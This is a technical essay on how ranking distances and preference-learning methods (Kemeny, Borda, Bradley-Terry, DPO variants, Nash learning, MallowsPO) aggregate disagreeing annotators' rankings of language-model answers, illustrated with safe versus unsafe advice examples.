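None of the five distances determines which answer to show, because A, B and C each head one of Kendall's three rankings, one of Cayley's three, and two of the full six. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings, so no fair rule, meaning one that ignores the names, can favor one answer over the others.

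The distances give different answers once the groups differ in size. Suppose five annotators rank A, B, C, four rank B, C, A and two rank C, A, B. The majorities still form a cycle, with A ahead of B by seven to four, B ahead of C by nine to two, and C ahead of A by six to five. Kendall distance gives A, B, C, which goes against only the narrowest majority, with a total of 12. The footrule and Hamming distance also give A, B, C, with totals of 24 and 18. Squared Spearman distance gives B, A, C, with a total of 34 against 36 for A, B, C, because B's places add up to 20 and A's to 21.

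Cayley distance still gives a three-way tie, with A, C, B; B, A, C; and C, B, A each at a total distance of 11. All three are one exchange away from every annotator's ranking, so the number of people who hold each view doesn't affect the result until one view has more than half the votes.

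## Near-ties and almost identical answers

The annotators in the examples so far had an opinion about every pair of answers. An annotator who cannot tell two answers apart still has to put one above the other, because a strict ranking does not allow ties, and the resulting order looks the same as a firm preference. If a second annotator happens to pick the opposite order, all five distances count this as a disagreement as large as any other swap of neighbours.

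### Four paraphrases and a can of petrol

Suppose the model gives five new answers to the wasps' nest question. A, B, C and D all recommend a pest controller in slightly different words, and E again recommends petrol. The reference ranking is A, B, C, D, E. The table shows how far three annotators' rankings are from it.

| Annotator's ranking | Kendall | Cayley | Hamming | Footrule | Squared Spearman |
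| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, C, B, A, E (paraphrases reversed) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| A, B, C, E, D (petrol up one place) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E, A, B, C, D (petrol first) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 20 |

The annotator who reversed the paraphrases differs from the reference only in preferring certain wordings, yet is further from it under all five distances than the annotator who ranked the petrol answer above one of the safe answers. Under Kendall distance, reversing the paraphrases puts an annotator even further from the reference than ranking the petrol answer first. Under the footrule and squared Spearman distances, the two are equally far from it.

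A full reversal is the worst case, but randomly ordering the paraphrases also produces a larger distance, on average, than moving the petrol up one place. If two annotators order the paraphrases at random and both put the petrol last, their average distance is 3 under Kendall, 1.9 under Cayley, 3 under Hamming, 5 under the footrule and 10 under squared Spearman distance.

The Kemeny ranking copes with this noise fairly well, because each pair of answers adds its own votes to the total. If everyone puts the petrol answer last, it stays last however they order the paraphrases. But if developers discard the annotators furthest from the consensus by this distance, they would drop the one with preferences about wording and keep the one who favors the petrol answer.

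A Mallows model also misrepresents annotators when some answers are nearly identical. Suppose every annotator puts the petrol last and orders the paraphrases at random. Their average Kendall distance from A, B, C, D, E is 3, and the best-fitting Mallows model, which reproduces that average, has a dispersion of about 0.59. Under this model, 56% of annotators would rank the petrol above at least one paraphrase and about 5% would rank it first, although no annotator did either. The model has one dispersion for the whole ranking, so fitting the randomness among the paraphrases also makes the petrol's position vary.

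### Rankings with ties

The obvious repair is to let annotators declare ties. The distances then have to compare rankings that contain them. *Partial rankings* (2018) gives a definition that Ronald Fagin and colleagues proposed for Kendall distance. A pair in opposite order counts 1, as before, and a pair that is tied in only one of the rankings counts p, a penalty that the user chooses:

K(p) = pairs in opposite order + p · (pairs tied in exactly one ranking)

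Two annotators who both tie the four paraphrases and put the petrol last are now at distance 0. If one of them puts the petrol first instead, the distance is 4, so the disagreement about petrol outweighs the one about wording. If one annotator ties the paraphrases and the other ranks them strictly, the distance is 6p.

The triangle inequality limits the choice of p. The direct distance from "A above B" to "B above A" is 1, and the distance by way of a tie is 2p, so K(p) can be a metric only if p is at least ½. At p = ½, a tie lies halfway between the two orders. At p = 0, a tie would be at distance 0 from both orders, although they are at distance 1 from each other.

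Under both Spearman distances, tied answers share the average of the places they take up, so the four paraphrases, in places 1 to 4, each get 2.5. Any strict order of the paraphrases is then at a footrule distance of 4 from the tie, half the distance between two opposite orders. Under squared Spearman distance, the tie is 5 from any strict order and opposite orders are 20 apart, so annotators who declare ties are relatively close to everyone. The consensus under this distance still orders the answers by average place. In an honours thesis, Wilke credits Fagin and four co-authors with extending the footrule to ties by averaging places. Their paper *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proposes several metrics and proves that they are within constant multiples of each other.

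Cayley and Hamming distance are harder to extend to ties. Cayley distance counts exchanges of two answers, and it is undefined here because no exchange turns a tie into a strict order. Under Hamming distance, the tied paraphrases are all in place 2.5, which matches no place in a strict order, so they differ from every strict order in all four positions, as much as two opposite orders do. One could break the ties in every possible way and take the smallest distance, but the tie would then be at distance zero from all 24 orders of the paraphrases. Taking the largest would put the tie at a Cayley distance of 3 from D, C, B, A, E, although A, B, C, D, E is at a distance of only 2 from that order.

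These definitions also require that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Annotators' judgments don't always follow this rule. An annotator may not notice that B is slightly longer than A, or that C is slightly longer than B, but still notice that C is longer than A. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* therefore distinguishes tied candidates from incomparable ones, for which the rule need not hold. Sorting answers into a few ordered categories, one of two kinds of partial ranking in *Comparison of Partially Ranked Lists*, avoids the problem by setting boundaries between categories, though two neighbouring answers can end up on different sides of a boundary.

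### Cheaper swaps for similar answers

Declared ties only help if annotators use them. Another repair keeps the rankings strict and makes it cheap to swap similar answers. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, proposed this for web search, where swapping two nearly duplicate results should cost little even at the top of the list. Their version of Kendall distance adds up a dissimilarity D for each pair in opposite order, instead of 1:

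K_D = Σ D(i, j), over all pairs i, j in opposite order

They also define a footrule of this kind and prove that the two distances stay within a factor of three of each other.

*A Novel Distance-Based Approach to Constrained Rank Aggregation* (Farnoud, Milenkovic and Touri, 2012) applies the idea to Cayley distance. Each exchange of two items has a weight, and the distance is the smallest total weight of exchanges that turns one ranking into the other. In the paper's example, exchanging two cities has weight 1 if they are in the same country, 2 if they are on the same continent but in different countries, and 3 otherwise. The distance from (Helsinki, Sydney, Vienna, Melbourne) to (Melbourne, Vienna, Helsinki, Sydney) is 6. Exchanging Helsinki and Sydney adds 3, then Melbourne and Sydney adds 1, and Vienna and Helsinki adds 2.

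Suppose the weight is 0.05 for two paraphrases and 1 for a paraphrase and the petrol. The three annotators are then at these distances from the reference:

| Annotator's ranking | Kendall weighted by dissimilarity | Weighted exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrases reversed | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Petrol up one place | 1 | 1 |
| Petrol first | 4 | 1.15 |

Both distances now treat reversed paraphrases as a small difference. But with weighted exchanges, ranking the petrol answer first is hardly worse than ranking it fourth, because a single exchange can move it to any position and the remaining exchanges, among the paraphrases, add little to the distance. The Kendall version is better for a system that shows one answer, because it adds 1 for each safe answer that the petrol answer overtakes.

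The discount also has to be large. Four paraphrases form six pairs, so reversing their order adds less distance than moving the petrol answer up one place only if D is below 1/6. For ten paraphrases, which form 45 pairs, D has to be below 1/45.

Weighting pairs by dissimilarity changes the distances between rankings, but it can change the consensus only when the majority preferences form a cycle. Under K_D, each pair adds its dissimilarity times the number of annotators whom the merged ranking overrules. If one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it overrules only the minority each time, so it has the smallest total for any positive weights. In a cycle, every ranking must overrule at least one majority, and overruling a majority of a given size adds less to the total when the two answers are similar than when they are very different.

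With weighted exchanges, the consensus can change more. Farnoud and colleagues, who wanted to produce diverse lists, for instance of job candidates, give an example with four candidates of two types. Every voter's ranking alternates between the types. The Kemeny ranking puts both candidates of one type on top, while the consensus under weighted exchanges alternates as the voters' rankings do. For a language model, weighted exchanges would make a pattern on which annotators agree, such as putting safe answers first, more likely to remain in the consensus when they disagree about wording.

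This depends on how one measures similarity. Two answers about a child's fever could be identical except that one gives ten times the dose. With a measure based on wording, swapping them in a ranking would add almost nothing to the distance.

### When the votes split evenly

Suppose eleven annotators rank two neighbouring answers, and six put A above B while five put B above A. The Kemeny ranking puts A above B, as it would if all eleven had preferred A. The gap between the answers' average places does reflect the split, but sorting by average place discards the size of that gap. If the two answers hold the first two places, their averages are 16/11 for A and 17/11 for B, a gap of 0.09, whereas a unanimous panel would give a gap of 1. When v of the m annotators prefer the leading answer, the gap is (2v − m)/m.

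An odd number of annotators always produces a majority, even if none of them can tell the answers apart. If the eleven annotators each tossed a coin, they would split eight to three or more unevenly about 23% of the time, which could easily be mistaken for a real preference.

With an even number of voters, the consensus may not be unique. In another example from Farnoud and colleagues, four votes on three candidates have two Kemeny rankings, 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3, each at a total distance of 4 from the votes. Two voters prefer candidate 1 to candidate 2, and two prefer the opposite. Average places don't break the tie, because both candidates' places add up to 7. A computer program that must return one ranking picks between them by some convention, and people who see only the result can't tell that there was a tie.

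Training can also widen a small gap. If six of eleven labels favour A, a majority of one vote, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score gap is log(6/5), or about 0.18. With β = 0.1, the formula for the trained model's probabilities multiplies the odds of A against B by (6/5)¹⁰, which is about 6. So if the original model produced A and B equally often, the trained model produces A about six times as often as B. With an exact split, the odds would not change.

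### How often annotators tie or contradict each other

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied individual annotators' judgments in two data sets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers. Four annotators judged each pair, either marking one answer as slightly or significantly better or declaring a tie. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators gave each answer a separate score from 1 to 5. The paper treats a difference of 1 between the two answers' scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

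Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures exclude the most obvious near-ties, which are pairs for which all the annotators chose a tie or only a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other.

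Most of these disagreements do not look random. The researchers read small samples of the disputed pairs and often found several causes for one pair. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Errors in an answer played a part in only 14% and 24%. Some disagreements concerned refusals and safety.

An even split can mean that nobody cares which answer wins, or that half the annotators strongly want one and half the other. A strict ranking looks the same in both cases. Giving little weight to swaps between answers with the same content would be right for people who don't mind length, but it would also discount the preferences of those who do.

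In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), however, stylistic factors appear in only 5.9% of annotators' written reasons, which the paper attributes to its guidance to focus on substance. That figure doesn't cover length, because verbosity is one of the data set's main attributes. Annotators may also leave out reasons they think they shouldn't have. The successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), limits explanations to one or two sentences. Their average length fell from 483 characters to 215, so there is less evidence of whether a choice was close.

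Zhang and colleagues also tested how reward models score pairs that most annotators called a tie. In these pairs, a Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the answer it favoured an average 66% chance of winning, where 50% would mean no preference. The average was 79% for pairs with an agreed winner. When they trained the model on every annotator's label instead, the averages fell to 58% for ties and 67% for pairs with an agreed winner. A language model acting as a judge named a winner in 43% of the agreed ties in MultiPref and 52% of those in HelpSteer2.

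### Training on ties

Many developers discard near-ties before training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that Llama 3's developers left out pairs of similar answers when they used DPO, and that Qwen2's developers kept only the best and worst of several answers. The paper tests two ways of keeping the ties. Each replaces the Bradley-Terry model with a statistical model that has three outcomes: win, loss and tie.

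The first comes from Rao and Kupper, who in 1967 supposed that a judge notices a difference only above some threshold α. If d is the difference between the two answers' scores, then

P(first answer wins) = σ(d − α)
P(second answer wins) = σ(−d − α)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The second is Davidson's model of 1970, in which the probability of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning. It keeps the odds between the two answers the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues set both models so that two equally good answers tie half the time. At a score gap of 3, where Bradley-Terry gives the better answer a 95% chance, Rao and Kupper's model gives it 87% with an 11% chance of a tie, and Davidson's gives it 67% with a 30% chance of a tie.

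The training loss pushes the two scores apart when a pair has a winner and pulls them together when the pair is tied. Ordinary DPO has no term that pulls scores together, so it can only treat a tied pair as a win for one side.

For the main experiment, a translation model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and a program scored them. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation as the winner, made the model worse. When the tied pairs were added using either of the three-outcome losses, the model translated about as well as one trained by DPO on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model. Experiments with summaries gave the same results.

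But discarding ties does not train a model to give tied answers similar scores. On new tied pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs almost always gave one translation a probability of winning close to 1. Its score gaps on these pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. For the model trained with Rao and Kupper's loss, the average was 0.0 and the standard deviation 1.3. That model also recognized 72% of tied pairs as ties, against 33% for the model trained on clear pairs, but it recognized 75% of clear pairs, against 87%. A scoring program produced these ties, so the experiment does not show how the losses perform when people disagree about style.

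A tie label doesn't show whether people were indifferent or split into two camps. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these cases with a reward model that predicts an average score and a variance for each answer. The variance indicates how much people differ about that answer. When two scores drawn from these distributions differ by less than 0.5, the result counts as a tie. A difference of up to 1.5 counts as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. On MultiPref, the model ranked a significantly disputed pair as more disputed than an undisputed one about 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model reached 46%.

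### Margins that depend on similarity

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, build similarity into the loss itself. Their method, SA-DPO, demands that the preferred answer lead by a margin, which is larger the more the two answers differ:

−log σ(gap − τ · Δ(y, y′))

Here the gap is the difference between the rewards that DPO computes for the two answers y and y′, Δ measures how different the answers are, and τ sets the scale. Suggested choices for Δ include the distance between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning.

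The case for a margin rests on pairs for which a model can produce only tiny score gaps. Giving both answers the same score then achieves almost the lowest possible loss, so a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the answers are in the correct order. A wrong order hardly matters for a true near-tie, but it matters a great deal when two answers differ only in the dose.

For identical answers Δ is zero, and the loss is that of ordinary DPO. SA-DPO therefore never treats a pair as a tie; it still trains the model to prefer the labelled winner, only without requiring an extra margin. Mohri and Zhong trained models on 100 pairs of answers with the same meaning and almost the same wording. Ordinary DPO stopped at a loss of 0.17 and a gap of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached a loss of 0.003 and a gap of about 6.3. They count this as a success because the training converged. But a gap of 6.3 means that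 the model assigns a probability of more than 99% to one of two synonymous answers being better, whereas a model that rated them equally would have a gap of zero. The two loss functions are also nearly the same for such pairs, so something else in the set-up probably explains the different results.

The results on ordinary preference data are more persuasive. On UltraFeedback, a large data set with preference labels from an AI model, SA-DPO put 73.4% of the more similar pairs in the labelled order, against 71.6% for DPO and 72.2% for SimPO, which uses the same margin for every pair. On the most ambiguous fifth, SA-DPO reached 70%, DPO 59% and SimPO 65%. No method could do much better than 50% if the labels for these pairs were arbitrary, so answers that are close in meaning can evidently differ in quality.

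Mohri and Zhong also suggest setting the margin by the difference between the scores that an existing reward model gives the two answers, which avoids this confusion. Two answers that differ only in the dose would then get a large margin, provided that the reward model is sensitive to the dose.

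## Standard reward-model training and the squared Spearman distance

Developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to comparisons from many annotators, as if everyone were a noisy judge of the same hidden scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when annotators want different things, such a model orders the answers by Borda count, which means by average place. Few developers intend this ordering, which is the consensus ranking under squared Spearman distance.

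### Why the scores follow average places

The theorem rests on three assumptions. Annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, there are unlimited comparisons, and the reward model can give each answer any score, whatever scores the others have. Let p(a, b) be the share of annotators who prefer a to b. Training then minimizes the sum, over all ordered pairs of different answers, of

−p(a, b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b))

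Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Setting the derivative with respect to r(a) to zero gives

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The right side is the average number of other answers that annotators rank below a, which is a's Borda score. The left side is the expected number of other answers that a beats under the fitted model. Training therefore matches each answer's total wins, but not necessarily the win rate in any single pair.

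Adding ½ to both sides turns the left side into f(r(a)), where f(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r(b)) and the sum now includes a itself. Since f is the same function for every answer and increases with t, an answer with more wins has a higher score.

An annotator who puts an answer in place k of n prefers it to n − k others, so the answer's Borda score is n minus its average place. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the score this way in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. In the fever example, B wins 3.45 of its four comparisons on average, C 2.45, A 2.18, D 1.45 and E 0.45. A reward model fitted to all these comparisons therefore ranks the answers B, C, A, D, E, which is the squared Spearman consensus.

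The full set of comparisons records how many places separate two answers, although a single comparison does not. An annotator who moves A from first to last among five answers takes away four of its wins, one for each answer it passes. Moving an answer further therefore has more effect on Bradley-Terry training, even though no formula in it uses places.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation appeared in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, because an answer that wins every comparison would otherwise have no finite best-fitting score. The penalty does not change the order of the answers.

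### Red, green and blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the consequences with five people who rank three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red beats green five times and blue twice, for a Borda score of 7. Blue beats each of the others three times, for a score of 6. Green beats blue twice, for a score of 2. Red wins, although three of the five people rank blue first.

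Solving the equations for the scores puts red 0.31 above blue and blue 1.24 above green. The fitted model therefore gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of the people prefer red to blue. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces red and blue equally often, the trained model would produce red about 21 times as often as blue.

If green is left out, blue beats red by three to two and gets the higher score, though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Everyone ranks green below red, so green could never be the right answer to show. It affects the result only because the two people who prefer red put green between red and blue.

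With more answers like green, a smaller minority can overrule the majority. As in the fever example, when there are n answers, just over 1/n of the annotators is enough, so with nine poor answers 10% of annotators can overrule the other 90%.

A language model usually generates the answers that annotators compare, so how often each kind of answer appears depends on the model. The theorem still holds if Borda scores weight each opponent by how often it appears. Suppose the model produces red and blue equally often and green the rest of the time. With the same five people, red scores higher than blue if more than a fifth of the sampled answers are green, and lower if fewer are. A developer who improves the model until it seldom produces green would reverse the order of the two good answers.

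Paraphrases of one poor answer have the same effect as several different poor answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies nearest to it. Ten paraphrases then share roughly the weight of one answer, and adding an eleventh hardly changes the scores. Someone still has to choose how to measure nearness, and the measure could treat two answers that differ only in a dose as near-duplicates. The weights also wouldn't help blue in the original example, where one green answer is enough.

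### Which comparisons reach the training data

Halpern and colleagues note that developers often convert rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained to follow instructions. If developers keep every pair and weight them equally, the Borda result applies. Many who use DPO keep only the best and worst answers, as Qwen2's developers did. Others reduce each pair to a majority label. The table shows what each choice does to the five rankings of colours.

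| Data kept | Red against blue | Red against green | Blue against green | Order of the fitted scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 2–3 | 5–0 | 3–2 | red, blue, green |
| Best and worst only | 2–0 | none | 3–0 | red, blue, green |
| One majority label per pair | 0–1 | 1–0 | 1–0 | blue, red, green |
| All pairs, green left out | 2–3 | none | none | blue, red |

If the data record only each person's best and worst colours, they don't show that three people prefer blue to red, because those three rank green last. The data then contain only two comparisons of red with blue, and red wins both.

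Keeping only each annotator's best and worst answers can also remove a compromise from the data. Suppose six annotators rank five answers A, B, C, D, E and five rank them E, B, C, D, A. If training uses all pairs, B ranks first because its average place is 2, while A's is 2.8. If it uses only the best and worst, six comparisons favor A over E and five favor E over A. B, which all eleven annotators ranked second, never appears, so its score depends on how the reward model generalizes from other answers.

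With best-and-worst data, when a strong penalty keeps all the scores small, each answer's score is proportional to the number of times it is ranked first minus the number of times it is ranked last. This gives the same order as the squared Spearman consensus of rankings in which all the middle answers are tied. Swapping two middle answers changes nothing. Swapping the bottom two replaces the rejected answer in the only pair that the annotator contributes, while the same swap changes one pair in ten when developers keep all the pairs.

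According to Halpern and colleagues, training on majority labels produces the Copeland rule, which orders answers by how many other answers a majority ranks below them. When the majority preferences are consistent with a single ranking, the Copeland ranking is again the Kemeny ranking, so the underlying distance is Kendall's.

Collecting a single label for each pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that training follows majorities in this case. The single label is the majority for its pair, so counting wins gives the Copeland order. But one annotator's label is weak evidence of what most people prefer.

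### Is the Borda count a fault?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider it a failure that red wins. They think a system should return an answer that most people put first, and that the presence of green should not affect the choice between red and blue.

The defence of Borda count is that it favours broadly acceptable answers. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note that the rule lowers the rank of polarizing answers. This helped the five annotators in the fever example who thought the dose was unsafe. The survey also reports the traditional criticism that such a rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

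Rankings alone don't determine whether red or blue would satisfy people more. If each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each colour, the same five rankings can put either colour ahead on average. If the two who prefer red value it at 1 and blue at 0, and the other three value blue at 1 and red at 0.9, the average utility is 0.94 for red and 0.6 for blue. If everyone still values their first choice at 1, but the two value blue at 0.9 and the three value red at 0.1, the averages are 0.46 for red and 0.96 for blue. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons of this kind.

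Borda count can also fail a minority that has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students with college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. If the only two answers were one with the grant and one without, all five ranking distances would produce the majority's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose first training a reward model to estimate a distribution of scores for each answer, which developers can then use cautiously.

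Annotators who understand the rule can exploit it. If the two people who prefer red honestly rank blue second and green third, blue beats red by 8 to 7 in Borda score. If they instead rank blue last, red wins by 7 to 6, which is the published example. The reward model cannot distinguish this exaggeration from a real objection. If two of the three people who prefer blue respond by ranking red last, blue wins by 6 to 5.

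Under Kendall distance, this manoeuvre would fail because more than half of the people share a ranking. A sincere safety objection from the same two people would also fail. Any rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike, so it matters whether annotators explain their low placements and whether anyone checks the explanations.

### When the reward model cannot score each answer freely

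A real reward model uses the same parameters for every answer, so changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, a linear reward model, which describes each answer by a fixed list of features and learns one weight per feature. They tested two requirements, unanimity and majority consistency. Unanimity requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking the model can produce, the scores follow that ranking.

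With unrestricted scores, Bradley-Terry training meets the demand for unanimity because Borda count does, but it fails the other demand, as the colours example shows. Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model can fail both under a wide family of convex losses, even when annotators supply complete rankings and their own preferences are linear.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with one annotator and three answers. The answers have features X = (1, 0), Y = (0, 0) and Z = (−0.05, 0.05), and the annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1. This gives X a value of 0.5, Y a value of 0 and Z a value of 0.025, so the annotator prefers Z to Y. If the reward model's weight vector can have a length of at most one, scaling the annotator's weights to that length gives the right order and a total loss of 1.68. Weights of about 1 and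 0.02 reduce the loss to 1.33 because they widen X's lead over the other two, but they put Z below Y. With several annotators, no explicit limit is needed, because comparisons on which they disagree already penalize large score differences.

Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A failure of unanimity then means an answer can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward. This can also happen with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width of two or more, provided the networks' parameters have a suitable limit.

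A linear model satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space equally, the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair, and at least two voters differ. It can still violate unanimity if the distances vary with direction. Developers could approach these conditions by rescaling the feature differences and giving rare kinds of comparison more weight.

Even a model trained on this ideal data set does not follow majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should, because in many applications a mixture of two groups' preferences might be better than the larger group's preferences alone. Much the same reasoning led Lederer and colleagues to the Squared Kemeny rule.

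Developers who want majorities to prevail can change the loss. Ge and colleagues replace the individual votes with majority labels, which makes a linear model satisfy majority consistency. But they prove that every linear rule that uses only majority labels can violate unanimity. A majority label is the same whether the vote was six to five or eleven to nothing, so the model may get the unanimous comparison wrong in order to fit the close one.

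Their own rule satisfies both requirements. It gives first place to the answer with the most majority wins among those that a linear model can rank first, then fills each later place the same way. At every step it rejects rankings that contradict a unanimous preference. A computer can do this quickly for a given list of answers, but the method searches through rankings instead of minimizing a loss, so it does not fit directly into ordinary training.

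### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle of majorities. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, each answer's score would have to be log 2 (about 0.69) higher than the next one's, but the three differences must add up to zero. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model with richer features can expose more such cycles, because it distinguishes answers that a cruder model treats as the same. In their experiments, an intermediate number of features often gave the best fit.

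A maximal lottery avoids the problem by giving each answer a probability of being shown. The probabilities are chosen so that, on average, annotators prefer an answer drawn from this lottery to one drawn from any other lottery at least half the time. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always shows it. In the colours example, that answer is blue, whether or not green is an option.

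In the earlier example with eleven annotators, A beats B by a margin of 3, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1. In a cycle of three answers, the lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so it shows A with probability 7/11, C with 3/11 and B with 1/11. Squared Spearman distance put B first, and Kendall distance put A first.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the idea to a whole language model. Developers first train a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer. Training then uses this model to compare the language model's answers with answers from other versions of itself, and rewards the ones that win. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the method approximates a maximal lottery. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the reference model, as in standard training.

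In the fever example, A beats every other answer by six votes to five, so a maximal lottery would always show A, even though five annotators think it unsafe. Kim and colleagues object more generally that when two answers are nearly tied, both Nash learning and unregularized standard training put all the probability on the one with slightly more support, so a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result. They also point out that raising an answer in people's rankings can reduce its probability in a maximal lottery, which never happens under Borda count.

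They propose showing each answer at least roughly in proportion to the share of annotators who rank it first. Choosing an annotator at random and showing their favourite would do this exactly, but those shares can't be determined from comparisons alone, so their method estimates which shares are compatible with the data. Proportional treatment makes sense for differences of taste. For the fever question, it would mean giving A to about six parents in eleven, but the safety of the dose doesn't depend on how many annotators prefer it.

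### Average satisfaction

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the methods by how well they serve people on average. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between two answers according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. The parameter η sets how closely choices follow utilities. With η = 5, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any trained model could reach to the average utility the method achieves.

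Noise in people's choices is useful because it can show how weakly they hold a preference. Suppose six of eleven people value the fever answer A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the other five value A at 0 and B at 1. With η = 5, the six choose B fairly often because they hardly care, so A wins only 34% of comparisons with B. A majority rule would then choose B, which has the higher average utility. With η = 50, the six almost always choose A despite their weak preference, and A wins 54% of the comparisons.

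Distortion therefore grows with η. If each person contributes one comparison, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least about η/2. For η = 5 this bound is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get at most about 40% of the average utility they could have had. Nash learning reaches the bound, so no method has a better worst case. For standard training without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, the worst-case distortion is between about η and a multiple of η².

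The difference is larger when training has to stay close to the reference model, as it usually does. Nash learning still guarantees a distortion of at most about η/2, while standard training and DPO can have distortion that grows exponentially with η. If developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing each independently, the distortion of standard training and DPO has no upper bound in terms of η.

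These results favour Nash learning as protection against the worst case, but they do not show that standard training does badly on typical data. The measure also limits how much harm to any one person can count. A parent whose child receives a dangerous dose loses at most 1, while ten people who each find an answer slightly clearer can together gain 1.

Collecting more information from each person could improve all of these methods. With only one comparison per person, a method cannot distinguish widespread indifference from an even split between opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of annotator and how common each type is. Response time can also indicate how strongly someone feels, and a system can record it without asking another question.

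## MallowsPO: Kendall and Spearman distances in the training loss

MallowsPO (Chen et al., ICLR 2025) builds Kendall or squared Spearman distance into the training loss instead of letting the distance depend on how developers merge votes. It also gives each prompt its own dispersion, because people agree more about what 1 + 1 is than about the best American city to live in.

### From a rank gap to a loss

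The method supposes that each prompt x has a central ranking of all possible answers and a dispersion φ(x). An answer's reward is minus its place in that ranking. For two answers s places apart, the chosen distance determines the chance that an annotator prefers the higher one:

Kendall: P = (s + 1)/(1 − φ^(s+1)) − s/(1 − φ^s)

Squared Spearman: P = σ(−2 log φ · s) = 1/(1 + φ^(2s))

The squared Spearman formula follows from Mallows's account of a person who compares answers two at a time. If two answers are s places apart in the correct ranking, the person is φ^(2s) times as likely to get their order wrong as right. Multiplying these factors over all the reversed pairs in a ranking gives φ raised to twice the sum of their gaps, and this exponent is the squared Spearman distance. For example, C, B, A reverses two pairs that are one place apart and one pair that is two places apart, so its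 distance from A, B, C is 2 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 8. (A worked example in the paper's main text wrongly gives 4; the appendix has 8.) Squared Spearman distance therefore counts the same reversed pairs as Kendall distance, but weights each by how far apart the two answers are in the correct ranking.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which this matters, comparing the rankings B, A, D, C and A, C, D, B with the central ranking A, B, C, D. Each reverses two pairs, so both have a Kendall distance of 2. Their squared Spearman distances are 4 and 6, because the second ranking moves B below D, which was two places away. With a dispersion of 0.5, the Kendall model makes the two rankings equally likely, while the squared Spearman model makes B, A, D, C four times as likely as the other. The squared Spearman result is the wrong way round for a system that shows one answer, because only B, A, D, C changes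 what the user sees.

In training, the difference between the DPO rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer replaces the unknown rank gap. With that difference written as "gap", the losses for one comparison are

Squared Spearman: −log σ(−2 log φ(x) · gap)

Kendall: −log g(gap)

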